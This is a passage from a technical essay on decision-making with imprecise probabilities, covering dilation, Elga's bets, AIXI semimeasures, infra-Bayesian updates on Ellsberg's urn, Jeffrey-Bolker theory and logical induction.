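White also argued that dilation violates the reflection principle, which requires an agent's present probability to equal its expected future probability. The agent knows in advance that its probability for heads will spread to the whole interval, so it seems that the interval should already be that wide. But each distribution in the set satisfies the principle. A distribution's probability for heads becomes $y$ on agreement and $1-y$ on disagreement, and since each outcome has probability 1/2, the expected value is 1/2, which is its present value. The two later states of belief also differ, even though they give the same interval for heads, because a distribution that moves up on agreement moves down on disagreement. This answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves open how the agent should act on what it has learned.

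The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Dilation breaks this guarantee for a maximin agent. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. Before hearing anything, the agent expects to gain 10 cents under every distribution, so it buys. After hearing either message, its expected outcome ranges from a loss of 40 cents to a gain of 60 cents, so it refuses. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 10 cents not to hear the message. A Bayesian with $y=0.9$ would want to hear the message, because buying on agreement and refusing on disagreement would raise its expected gain from 10 cents to 25.

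The maximin agent could keep its 10 cents if it decided beforehand to buy the ticket regardless of what it heard, and stuck to that decision. It loses the money because it re-evaluates the ticket after updating and reverses its preference. Infra-Bayesianism fixes this reversal by changing how agents update. According to the encyclopedia, Bradley and Steele have argued that part of Good's result still holds for ordinary credal sets.

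Too much openness can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose an agent's probability for a hypothesis covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, and it then sees evidence that is a hundred times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The interval does not shrink, because for every number between 0 and 1 there is some starting probability that the evidence would move to that number. Walley regarded this as a fair consequence of claiming to know nothing, and pointed out that slightly less extreme starting intervals do allow learning. For example, the same evidence would move an interval from 0.1 to 0.9 to one from about 0.92 to 0.999.

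### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that no reasonable rule connects imprecise beliefs to action. In Elga's example, an agent who cares only about money knows that it will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and will learn nothing about the weather in between. Bet A loses \$10 if it rains tomorrow and wins \$15 otherwise. Bet B wins \$15 if it rains and loses \$10 otherwise. Taking both bets guarantees a \$5 gain, so rejecting both is foolish however likely the agent thinks rain is.

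A Bayesian never rejects both bets, because it turns down A only if its probability of rain is at least 0.6 and B only if that probability is at most 0.4. Suppose instead that an agent's probability for rain covers the interval from 0.1 to 0.8. Its expected gain then ranges from −\$5 to \$12.50 for A and from −\$7.50 to \$10 for B. Under E-admissibility or maximality, the agent may refuse each bet when it is offered, so it may refuse both. Levi recognized and accepted this consequence. In his view, a rational agent does not have to use the same distribution for both choices.

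Elga considers several ways to forbid refusing both bets. An agent could bet as if its probability were the midpoint of the interval, 0.45. But it would then have exact betting odds, and if evidence can justify exact odds, there is little reason to object to exact probabilities. An agent could also narrow its interval after refusing A, so that it goes on to accept B, but it would then change its mind about the rain without any news about the rain. Or it could keep its beliefs the same and plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga objects that an agent that has refused A and an agent that was never offered A have the same beliefs and face the same sums of money. If they care only about money, rationality cannot require different choices from them.

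One answer is that a maximin agent can look ahead. If it has taken A, refusing B leaves it with a lower expectation of −\$5, while accepting B secures \$5, so it will accept. If it has refused A, B has a lower expectation of −\$7.50, so it will refuse B. The agent is therefore choosing between a certain \$5 and nothing, and it takes both bets. It also passes Elga's test about money, since it treats B the same way whether it refused A or was never offered it. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga credits this answer to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich and accepts that maximin escapes his argument. He adds that a maximin agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, as the agent with the 40-cent ticket does.

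Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that agents with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets, and Elga admits that he has no further argument for calling this irrational. Bradley and Steele also point out that his reasoning would equally show that no two goods are incomparable, since someone who cannot rank two careers can also refuse two offers in turn and end up worse off than if they had accepted both. Elga's example therefore shows that an agent with a credal set should consider its earlier and later choices at each step, but not that every belief must be precise.

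### Complexity does not decide what to leave open

Since openness has these drawbacks, an agent needs some account of when to use it. It is not enough to say that the world is too complex to model. Nearly every environment is more complex than the agents in it, and this does not determine which probabilities should be intervals or how wide the intervals should be.

In one of Elga's examples, someone has tossed a bent coin thousands of times, 83 percent of the tosses have landed heads, and statistical tests have found no pattern. The probability of heads on the next toss is clearly about 83 percent, even though nobody can model every muscle and air current behind it. In another example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag, and no number stands out as the probability that the next object will also be toothpaste. The two cases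 differ in the evidence available, and an observer with unlimited computing power but the same evidence would still have no obvious number for the bag.

Someone who adopts credal sets because agents are smaller than their worlds still needs a separate reason for leaving any particular question open. A Bayesian may suggest leaving a probability open only if doing so improves decisions enough to justify the more complicated model. This test does not supply that reason, because the two sides disagree about the probabilities needed to score the decisions.

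### A hypothesis that falls silent

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find one such reason inside a theory that looks thoroughly Bayesian. Hutter's AIXI mixes hypotheses that programs generate. Some of these programs stop producing predictions after a while, and since no algorithm can pick them out in advance, AIXI has to include them. For a sequence of bits, such a hypothesis $\nu$ satisfies only

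$$\nu(x0)+\nu(x1)\le\nu(x),$$

where an ordinary probability measure would require equality. A hypothesis might give the next bit probability 0.5 of being 0 and probability 0.3 of being 1, with 0.2 missing.

Researchers have often read the missing 0.2 as a chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent means death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying, and they propose to read it as ignorance instead. The hypothesis then stands for a credal set, which contains every probability measure that gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does. These measures can split the missing 0.2 between the two bits in any proportion, so the probability of a 0 ranges from 0.5 to 0.7.

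To evaluate a non-negative, bounded utility $f$, they use the *Choquet integral*, a way of averaging that does not need the probabilities to add up. For hypotheses of this kind, it equals the lower expectation:

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db=\min_{p}E_p(f),$$

where $p$ ranges over the credal set. Suppose a 0 is worth 10 and a 1 is worth 4. The utility is at least 4 whatever happens, which contributes 4. It exceeds 4 only if the bit is 0, an event to which $\nu$ gives 0.5, and this contributes another $6\times0.5=3$. The total is 7, which is also what one gets by assigning all of the missing 0.2 to the worse bit. If the agent counts the missing 0.2 as death and death as worth nothing, the total is only 6.2.

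For AIXI in its usual form, the two readings can agree. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals the standard value if rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible. Under these conditions, the worst continuation of a history gives zero reward forever, and so does death. The standard agent therefore already acts, in effect, as a maximin agent with respect to whatever its hypotheses fail to predict.

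In other environments the two readings lead to different actions. Wyeth and Hutter describe one in which an agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2 at each step, and half of the remaining probability goes missing whenever it reaches for the 2. The reward at step $t$ counts with weight $2^{-t}$. An agent that always takes 1 scores 1. If missing probability means death, an agent that always reaches for 2 scores only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the missing half goes to the worst possible rewards, which are 1 at every step because no smaller reward exists. The score $V$ then satisfies

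$$V=\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac12V\right),$$

which gives $V=4/3$, so reaching for the 2 is now better. With negative rewards the contrast runs the other way. An agent that expects only negative rewards gains by dying, and earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter found suicidal behaviour in such agents. On the ignorance reading, silence offers no escape, since the agent assumes the worst rewards that could follow.

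The ignorance reading also has a computational advantage. If the utility is non-negative and continuous, and a program can approximate both the utility and the probabilities from below, then a program can also approximate the resulting value from below. On the death reading this can fail, for example when some rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance alone justifies pessimism. They suggest that one might instead look for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability, so that the agent again has a single probability for every bit. Ray Solomonoff did this by ignoring the hypotheses that predict no next bit and rescaling the remaining predictions to sum to one.

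## What does infra-Bayesianism add to sets of distributions?

The agent in the 40-cent ticket example planned to buy the ticket but refused after hearing a message, even though buying had a positive expected gain under every distribution in its credal set. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, keeps the sets and the maximin rule but changes how the agent updates. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy said that they took the sets from the existing theory of imprecise probability, and that their main novelty was connecting that theory to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. Such an agent acts over a long series of observations, so it matters a great deal whether each update undoes its earlier plans.

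### A prior over sets

An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but each hypothesis $H_i$ is a set of distributions. To evaluate a policy with payoff $f$, the agent finds the lower expectation under each hypothesis and averages the results, using its prior weights $w_i$:

$$V(f)=\sum_i w_i\,\min_{p\in H_i}E_p(f).$$

Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 to a copying rule, under which every second bit repeats the one before and the other bits can be anything, and weight 1/2 to the hypothesis that every bit is a fair coin toss. A ticket that pays a dollar if bit 8 equals bit 7 is worth a dollar under the copying rule and 50 cents under the coin-toss hypothesis, so the agent values it at 75 cents. A ticket that pays a dollar if bit 7 is a 1 is worth nothing under the copying rule, because the rule's set includes distributions in which bit 7 is certain to be a 0.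 It is worth 50 cents under the coin-toss hypothesis, so the agent values it at 25 cents.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) calls this weighted combination a classical mixture. It contrasts this with a Knightian mixture, which pools the sets without weights and takes the worst case over all of them. In a Knightian mixture, the ticket on bit 8 equalling bit 7 would be worth only 50 cents.

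The difference matters most when the agent has a hypothesis under which any option could turn out worthless. Suppose it gives this hypothesis 5 percent of its weight. In a classical mixture, the hypothesis adds zero to every option's score, so the other 95 percent decides the ranking. In a Knightian mixture, every option would score zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them. An infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses, instead of planning for the worst outcome it can imagine.

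### A plan that reverses itself

Suppose someone will draw a marble from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow, and then tell the agent whether it is yellow. The agent can choose a ticket that pays a dollar on red or yellow, or one that pays a dollar on blue or yellow. Let $p$ be the probability of blue, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, so yellow has probability $2/3-p$. Before the draw, a maximin agent chooses the blue-or-yellow ticket, because its expected value in dollars is always 2/3, while the other's is $1-p$, which can be as low as 1/3.

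Now the agent hears that the marble is not yellow. If it conditions each distribution separately, the probability of red becomes

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+p},$$

which falls from 1 to 1/3 as $p$ rises from 0 to 2/3. Blue gets the remainder, which ranges from 0 to 2/3. The worst case is now 1/3 for the ticket that pays on red and 0 for the one that pays on blue, so the agent wants to swap tickets. An agent that always swaps at this point has, in effect, chosen the red-or-yellow ticket from the start. By its own original standard, that plan is worth 1/3 instead of 2/3, so it would have paid up to 33 cents to stop itself from swapping.

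Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, work through the same reversal with climate policies and experts in place of tickets and distributions. A preference that avoids such reversals is *dynamically consistent*. By their definition, an agent prefers $f$ to $g$ after learning an event exactly when it already preferred the plan "$f$ if the event happens, $g$ otherwise" to $g$.

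Separate conditioning goes wrong here because it discards two facts about the worst case for the blue ticket, $p=0$, where the urn has no blue marbles. Under that distribution, the agent had only a one-in-three chance of hearing "not yellow" and a two-in-three chance of winning on yellow.

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) treats the choice of updating rule as a choice between two games, in which a bookie picks a distribution from the set and the agent acts after making an observation. If the bookie has to pick before the observation, no choice of $p$ can lower the blue-or-yellow ticket's value below 2/3. If the bookie can wait until the agent has heard "not yellow", choosing $p=0$ makes the ticket worthless. The urn's contents don't change between the draw and the announcement, so the first game seems the better model of Ellsberg's problem.

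### Keeping the value of what did not happen

Kosoy and Appel's update stores both of the facts that separate conditioning erases. It works on *affine measures*, which are pairs $(\lambda\mu,b)$. Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda\ge 0$ is a scale factor, and $b\ge 0$ is a constant called the offset. The value of a payoff $f$ under an affine measure is

$$\lambda E_\mu[f]+b.$$

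An *infradistribution* $\Psi$ is a set of affine measures, and its expectation is the infimum of their values, which means the lowest value or the limit that the values approach from above:

$$\underline{E}_\Psi[f]=\inf_{(\lambda\mu,b)\in\Psi}\bigl(\lambda E_\mu[f]+b\bigr).$$

The full definition adds technical conditions, including that the set is closed and convex. Payoffs range from 0 to 1. A payoff of 0 in every history must have a value of 0, and a payoff of 1 in every history must have a value of 1. A credal set is the special case in which every $\lambda$ is 1 and every $b$ is 0.

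Kosoy told Filan that she finds another description more elegant. A probability distribution can be seen as a linear function from payoffs to expected values, so the value of an average of two payoffs equals the average of their values. For an infradistribution, the value of the average may be higher, a property called concavity. In the urn, for example, a ticket on blue and a ticket on yellow are each worth nothing in the worst case, but a half share of each is worth 1/3 of a dollar in total.

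To update, the agent needs to know what it observed and what its plan would have earned otherwise. Let $L$ be 1 in the histories that fit the observation and 0 in the rest, and let $g$ be the payoff that the agent's plan would have earned in the histories now ruled out. As Aryal and colleagues write it, each affine measure changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\,b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\,b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\bigr).$$

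The first part, $\lambda\mu L$, keeps only the histories that fit the observation and doesn't scale them back up. A distribution that gave the observation a low probability therefore ends up with little weight. The second part adds the expected payoff from the deleted histories, $\lambda\mu((1-L)g)$, to the offset.

In the urn example, both tickets pay a dollar on yellow, so $g=1$ there. After the agent hears "not yellow", each original distribution leaves a weight of 1/3 on red and $p$ on blue, with an offset of $2/3-p$. The table compares the two ways of updating for three values of $p$.

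| Probability of blue before the draw | Red ticket, separate conditioning | Blue ticket, separate conditioning | Offset | Red ticket, infra-Bayesian update | Blue ticket, infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 |
| Worst case | 1/3 | 0 | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

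The infra-Bayesian agent keeps its blue ticket. It needs both the scale factor and the offset to do this, because without the offset the red ticket would be worth 1/3 and the blue ticket would be worth $p$, which can be zero.

The last step is normalisation. The agent subtracts the value of getting 0 in the remaining histories, then divides by the gap between the values of getting 1 and getting 0 there. In this example the two values are already 1 and 0, so nothing changes. If we write $f_Lg$ for the plan that pays $f$ if the observation occurs and $g$ otherwise, the whole update becomes

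$$\underline{E}[f\mid L]=\frac{\underline{E}[f_Lg]-\underline{E}[0_Lg]}{\underline{E}[1_Lg]-\underline{E}[0_Lg]}.$$

Only the first term depends on $f$, and it is the value the agent gave the whole plan before observing anything. Updating therefore cannot change how the agent ranks its options, so the update is dynamically consistent.

A computer doesn't have to store every member of an infradistribution. Aryal and colleagues keep only the corners of the set, since these determine the worst case. For the urn, the corners are the affine measures for $p=0$ and $p=2/3$. The update is linear before normalisation, so it creates no new corners.

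The update also helps the agent with the 40-cent ticket. The ticket paid a dollar if a fair coin landed heads, and the agent was about to hear whether the toss agreed with an event of unknown probability $y$. Suppose the agent starts with 40 cents and plans to buy the ticket whatever it hears. If it hears that the two agree, its offset is what it would have expected to collect after the other message, which is $\tfrac12(1-y)$ dollars. Before normalisation, buying adds $\tfrac12y$, for a total of 50 cents whatever $y$ is. Refusing adds half of 40 cents, for a total that could be as low as 20 cents, so the agent buys as planned. It no longer has a reason to pay not to hear a free message, because it could always plan to ignore the message and would then stick to that plan.

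But the offset depends on the plan. If the agent had planned to refuse after hearing "disagree", its offset would be 20 cents. Buying after "agree" could then leave it with a total of only 20 cents, while refusing would guarantee 40 cents, so it would refuse. The update keeps the agent following its plan, but the agent still has to choose a good plan as a whole. Kosoy acknowledged in the interview that an agent with ordinary credal sets can also choose its entire policy in advance and follow it. With the new update, the agent can instead decide at each step from its current beliefs and still act as the policy would have required.

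### Beliefs that depend on lost payoffs

Suppose yellow now pays nothing and everything else stays the same. After hearing "not yellow", the agent's offset is zero for every $p$. Before normalisation, the red ticket is worth 1/3 and the blue ticket could be worth 0. A guaranteed dollar is worth $1/3+p$, which could be as low as 1/3. Normalisation divides all these values by 1/3.

| What yellow would have paid | Value of the red ticket after "not yellow" | Value of the blue ticket after "not yellow" |
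|---|---|---|
| A dollar | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

The agent has seen the same urn and heard the same news in both cases, yet it ranks the tickets in opposite ways. In the second case, it even values the red ticket as highly as a guaranteed dollar, although it has not learned that the marble is red. This strange result follows from the agent's preferences before the draw, when a ticket on red and a ticket on "red or blue" had the same lower expectation, 1/3.

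Unlike a Bayesian's probability for blue, an infra-Bayesian agent's updated belief depends on its utility function. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same prior and evidence can therefore end up with different beliefs if they want different things. An agent whose goals change also has to return to its original beliefs and recalculate the offset, because it can't tell from a single number which outcomes contributed to it.

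An infra-Bayesian agent also updates the weights on its hypotheses differently. It multiplies each weight by the denominator of the update formula, where a Bayesian agent would multiply by the probability of the observation. For "not yellow", the denominator is 1 if yellow pays a dollar and 1/3 if it pays nothing. This number measures how much the agent still has at stake after the observation, and it can be zero even for an event that the agent considered possible. Suppose the other colours would have paid nothing and the agent learns that the marble is blue. The denominator is then the lowest probability of blue, which is zero, so the update is undefined for that hypothesis, just as Bayes's rule is undefined for an event of probability zero. In a mixture, the hypothesis gets weight zero and only the others remain.

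Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) show in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* that no rule avoids this dependence if the agent is to keep both Ellsberg's preferences and its plans. Ellsberg's preferences call for betting on red if yellow pays nothing and on blue if yellow pays a dollar. Once the agent has ruled out yellow, the remaining choice is the same in both cases. An agent that considers only what remains must therefore choose the same way in both, which breaks its plan in one of them.

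Hanany and Klibanoff use a third option to show that the agent can't always avoid contradicting its plan by giving each remaining colour a probability of 1/2. With only the two original bets, that belief would make the agent indifferent, so it would never contradict either plan. In their urn, a third of the balls are black and the rest are red or yellow, with the probability of red between 1/4 and 5/12. The new option pays 19/36 of a dollar on black or red, and the same as the other bets on yellow. To stick to its original choice, the agent must give black a probability of at least 19/36 if yellow pays nothing and at most 17/36 if yellow pays a dollar, and no single belief satisfies both requirements.

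A Bayesian can fairly reply that Ellsberg's preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle even before the draw, and that the infra-Bayesian update only preserves this violation. The principle says that if two options pay the same amount on yellow, the choice between them should not depend on that amount. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* reports Walley's result that ordinary conditioning is, in a sense, the only coherent way to update a set of distributions, so an infra-Bayesian agent also has to give up that kind of coherence.

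If the agent starts with a single distribution, the dependence on lost payoffs disappears. The offset is then the same for every option, so the subtraction removes it, and the formula reduces to

$$\frac{E_\mu[Lf]}{\mu(L)},$$

which is the ordinary conditional expectation. With $p=1/3$, for instance, the red ticket is worth 1/2 after "not yellow" whatever yellow would have paid. More generally, Aryal and colleagues note that the update reduces to Bayes's rule if each hypothesis has only one affine measure that can matter to the worst case and the agent combines its hypotheses only by weighting them.

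### Other ways to keep a plan

Thirteen years before Kosoy and Appel, Hanany and Klibanoff found dynamically consistent updates for maximin agents. Their rules discard some of the distributions and apply Bayes's rule to the rest. In the urn with 30 red marbles, an agent that has chosen the blue-or-yellow ticket could keep only the distributions with $p$ of at least 1/3. Under these, blue is at least as likely as red once yellow is ruled out. The agent ends up with an ordinary credal set, but which distributions it may keep can depend on the other options it was offered. The infra-Bayesian update depends on the payoffs in the ruled-out histories but not on which options were offered.

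Bastianello and colleagues instead enlarge the set of distributions before the agent observes anything, adding every combination of one distribution's probability for "not yellow" with another's probabilities for red and blue given "not yellow". The enlarged set is called *rectangular*. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had proved that maximin with separate conditioning is dynamically consistent exactly when the set is rectangular. In the urn, "not yellow" can now have any probability from 1/3 to 1, and so can red given "not yellow". The lower expectation is then 0 for the blue-or-yellow ticket and 1/3 for the red-or-yellow ticket, so the agent prefers the red-or-yellow ticket from the start and does not reverse that preference after the observation.

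But the agent knows that exactly a third of the marbles are red, and the enlarged set contains distributions in which the probability of red is as low as 1/9 or as high as 1. As a result, the agent would rather bet on the 30 red marbles, with a lower expectation of 1/9, than on the 60 others, with a lower expectation of 0. Bastianello and colleagues accept this reversal as a reasonable response to the extra uncertainty that the announcement creates. It seems a serious drawback when the agent knows how many marbles are red. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps this knowledge, although its updated beliefs are harder to interpret.

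### Crisp and fuzzy hypotheses

Kosoy calls a hypothesis *crisp* if it is an ordinary credal set. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected payoff is at least the lower expectation, but otherwise the agent has no guarantee.

Updating a crisp hypothesis usually produces one that is not crisp. If the agent hears "not yellow" when yellow would have paid a dollar, the affine measure for each $p$ has scale $\lambda=1/3+p$ and offset $1-\lambda$. One can read $\lambda$ as the degree to which a distribution belongs to the hypothesis, which is then called *fuzzy*. A distribution of degree 1 counts in full, while one of degree 0 would have no effect, because it would give every option the maximum value of 1 and so could never be the worst case. The distribution in which the marble is certainly red belongs to degree 1/3, because its original version gave hearing "not yellow" a probability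 of 1/3.

The guarantee now depends on which distribution is true. The agent values the blue ticket at 2/3, so each distribution $\mu$ must satisfy

$$\lambda E_\mu[f]+(1-\lambda)\ge\tfrac23,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad E_\mu[f]\ge 1-\frac{1}{3\lambda}.$$

At degree 1 this guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3, at degree 2/3 it guarantees 1/2, and at degree 1/3 it guarantees 0. These payoffs equal the blue ticket's chances of winning for $p=2/3$, $p=1/3$ and $p=0$, respectively.

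An agent that fixes its whole policy in advance often does not need fuzzy hypotheses. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series, builds the theory of learning and decision-making with credal sets alone. It brings in more general objects only in its fifth part, to handle problems in which someone predicts what the agent will do.

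## Can an agent keep precise probabilities without complete worlds?

Credal sets and infra-Bayesian hypotheses leave questions open by using many distributions, each over complete worlds. An agent could instead keep a single probability for every belief and give up complete worlds. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed such a theory in the 1960s, and some people who study embedded agents now prefer it to Savage's.

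### Values for propositions

One of Savage's examples of an outcome is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the value of the swim depends on what might come of it, since a swimmer can get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp can drown. Jeffrey therefore attached both a probability and a *desirability* to every proposition the agent considers, including "I have a swim". If $A$ says that either $A_1$ or $A_2$ is true, and the two cannot both be true, then the desirability of $A$ is a weighted average:

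$$U(A)=\frac{P(A_1)\,U(A_1)+P(A_2)\,U(A_2)}{P(A_1)+P(A_2)}.$$

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.38 to a swim without cramp, which it values at 10, and 0.02 to a swim with cramp, which it values at −30. The desirability of swimming is then $(3.8-0.6)/0.4=8$. The −30 may itself be an average, for example of a one-in-ten chance of drowning, valued at −300, and a nine-in-ten chance of recovering, valued at 0. The agent can divide a proposition in this way whenever it helps, and stop at any point.

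The propositions form an algebra, which means that the negation of any member and the "or" of any two are also members. Bolker's algebra is atomless, so dividing propositions further never leads to a complete world. Kolmogorov had already studied algebras of this general kind in a 1948 paper, *Complete metric Boolean Algebras*, which Jeffrey translated (Kolmogorov 1995).

A Bayesian can reconstruct complete worlds from such an algebra. Marshall Stone proved that its propositions behave exactly like sets of points, where each point is a maximal consistent collection of propositions. This is almost word for word Adams's definition of a world. But in an atomless algebra each of these worlds has probability zero, and the agent never has to assign a value to one. So Jeffrey and Bolker remove complete worlds from the agent's calculations, but they don't show that no complete worlds exist.

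Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, give two reasons why Jeffrey's theory suits an embedded agent. Savage keeps acts apart from states, so his agent has no probability for "I will pick up the pen", whereas in Jeffrey's theory this is a proposition like any other. Savage's agent must also rank every function from states to outcomes, including "nuclear war if it rains, an alien attack if it doesn't", even if it thinks that rain could never have such effects. Jeffrey's agent can leave out whatever it considers impossible. Herrmann et al. stress that Jeffrey's theory is a framework for describing beliefs and values, which can be combined with different rules for choosing an act.

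Savage needs the far-fetched acts to measure an agent's probabilities, and without them the measurement is looser. Suppose an agent gives sunshine tomorrow a probability of 1/2, values sunshine at 1 and its absence at −1, and values every other proposition somewhere in between. Bolker's uniqueness theorem, which Broome sets out, allows us to choose a number $c$ and make the replacements

$$P'(A)=P(A)\,\bigl(1+c\,U(A)\bigr),\qquad U'(A)=\frac{U(A)}{1+c\,U(A)},$$

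as long as $1+c\,U(A)$ stays positive for every proposition. (The formulas assume a scale on which a tautology has desirability 0.) With $c=1/2$, the probability of sunshine becomes 3/4, its desirability becomes 2/3, and the desirability of no sunshine becomes −2. The agent's ranking of propositions does not change at all. Preferences settle the probabilities completely only if desirabilities have no upper and no lower limit. An agent of this kind can have precise probabilities, but its preferences may not show what they are.

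### Demski's case against utilities on worlds

Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) uses this framework to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On that view, a world is a physical configuration of the universe, a utility function assigns a number to each world, and a program can compute this number to any desired accuracy. An agent that cares about beauty would then need a utility function that identifies beauty from a list of particle positions. Demski would rather start from whatever the agent can think about, so that tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks.

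He illustrates the problem with computability using an agent that gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. If we write a world as a string with a 1 on the day of the press, a program can search for the 1 and output 10 when it finds it. On a string of endless zeros, the program searches forever, because no finite stretch of zeros rules out a later press. So no program can compute this utility function.

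Jeffrey's agent only needs a probability for "I will press the button at some point". Suppose it initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button and $2^{-(t+1)}$ to pressing it on day $t$. After $n$ days without a press, its probability of ever pressing is $1/(1+2^n)$, which falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9 over the first three days. The corresponding desirabilities are 0, −3.3, −6 and −7.8. All of these are easy to compute, and pressing the button at once is worth 10, so the agent presses it.

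Kosoy, in a review under Demski's post, replies that this works only for a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose instead that someone picks a program at random, and the agent presses the button on day $n$ if and only if the program halts after $n$ steps. A computer can work out the probability of any finite run of days. But the probability of an eventual press is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utilities. Such utilities can also leave an agent with no best plan. If each day of delay made the eventual press slightly more valuable, but never pressing were worst of all, the agent could improve on any plan to press by waiting one more day.

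Demski later said that he had set up a "false dichotomy" by conflating the case for using events instead of worlds with the case for uncomputable utilities. The argument about computability is weaker than the argument about particles, which is sound but counts only against worlds described in full physical detail. A Bayesian can define utility on Savage's small worlds instead. Jeffrey's advantage is that the averaging formula connects coarse and fine descriptions, so an agent that learns about atoms can add them to its propositions and keep what it already thought about chairs.

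### Prices on sentences

Every consistent complete world contains all the theorems of logic and arithmetic, so a Bayesian with a distribution over such worlds must be certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved. Jeffrey's theory has much the same problem, since it treats logically equivalent sentences as one proposition. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, drop the requirement that an agent be certain of every theorem. Demski builds his position more on their work than on Jeffrey's.

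"Logical Induction" treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 0.3. Each day, a slow *deductive process* adds finitely many proved sentences to a list, the agent posts its prices, and traders buy and sell at them. A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day, and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The amounts it trades must vary continuously with the prices.

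A trader *exploits* the market if it can win without limit while risking only a limited amount. Let $D_n$ be the sentences proved by day $n$, let $T_i$ be the trades made on day $i$, and let $\mathbb{W}$ be an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in $D_n$ true. The trader exploits the market if the set of possible values of its holdings,

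$$\Bigl\{\mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ consistent with }D_n\Bigr\},$$

is bounded below but not above. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, a trader can buy a share every day and make 50 cents on each one after the proof arrives. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If the axioms imply that at least one of two sentences is true, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents, then buying both costs 50 cents and returns at least a dollar. A *logical inductor* is a market that no such trader exploits.

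Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce these prices. A trader's purchases and sales vary continuously with the price, so between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. The program combines more and more traders into one large trader and sets each day's prices so that this trader has almost nothing to gain. Continuity also makes a stable price possible for a sentence about its own price.

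Walley arrived at credal sets by dropping de Finetti's requirement of a single price for each bet. Logical inductors keep the single price, but they are only guaranteed to avoid unbounded losses to bookmakers with limited computing power.

A logical inductor can therefore assign inconsistent probabilities on any given day. The one that Garrabrant and colleagues construct lists probabilities for finitely many sentences each day and gives every other sentence a probability of zero. If neither a sentence nor its negation is on the day's list, their probabilities add up to zero. Any distribution over complete worlds would make the sum 1, because exactly one of the two is true in each world. The listed probabilities can also conflict with one another, since discovering the conflict may take a long computation. The logical induction criterion allows such inconsistencies on any finite number of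 days.

In the limit, the inconsistencies disappear. The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high forever. The limiting prices form a probability distribution over the complete worlds consistent with the axioms. So the agent approaches a Bayesian ideal, though no program can compute that ideal for a theory as strong as ordinary arithmetic.

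Before that limit, a logical inductor can learn to predict statements it cannot yet prove. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The inductor learns to expect one of these outputs for each new input, long before anyone could finish running the program on it. It also learns to give a probability of about 10 percent to "this digit of π is a 7" for distant digits, if no quick method can predict them. These guarantees put no useful bound on how long the learning takes, and they cover only beliefs. As Demski acknowledges, an agent that reasons this way and gains something by waiting could put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will press it one day.

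### Possibilities nobody had thought of

An agent that leaves the finest detail out of its propositions will sometimes need to add some later. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, explains why this is a problem for a standard Bayesian. If the agent's hypotheses already have probabilities that sum to 1, a new hypothesis must start at zero, and updating never raises a probability of zero. Physicists who had divided all their confidence among nineteenth-century theories could therefore never have come to believe general relativity.

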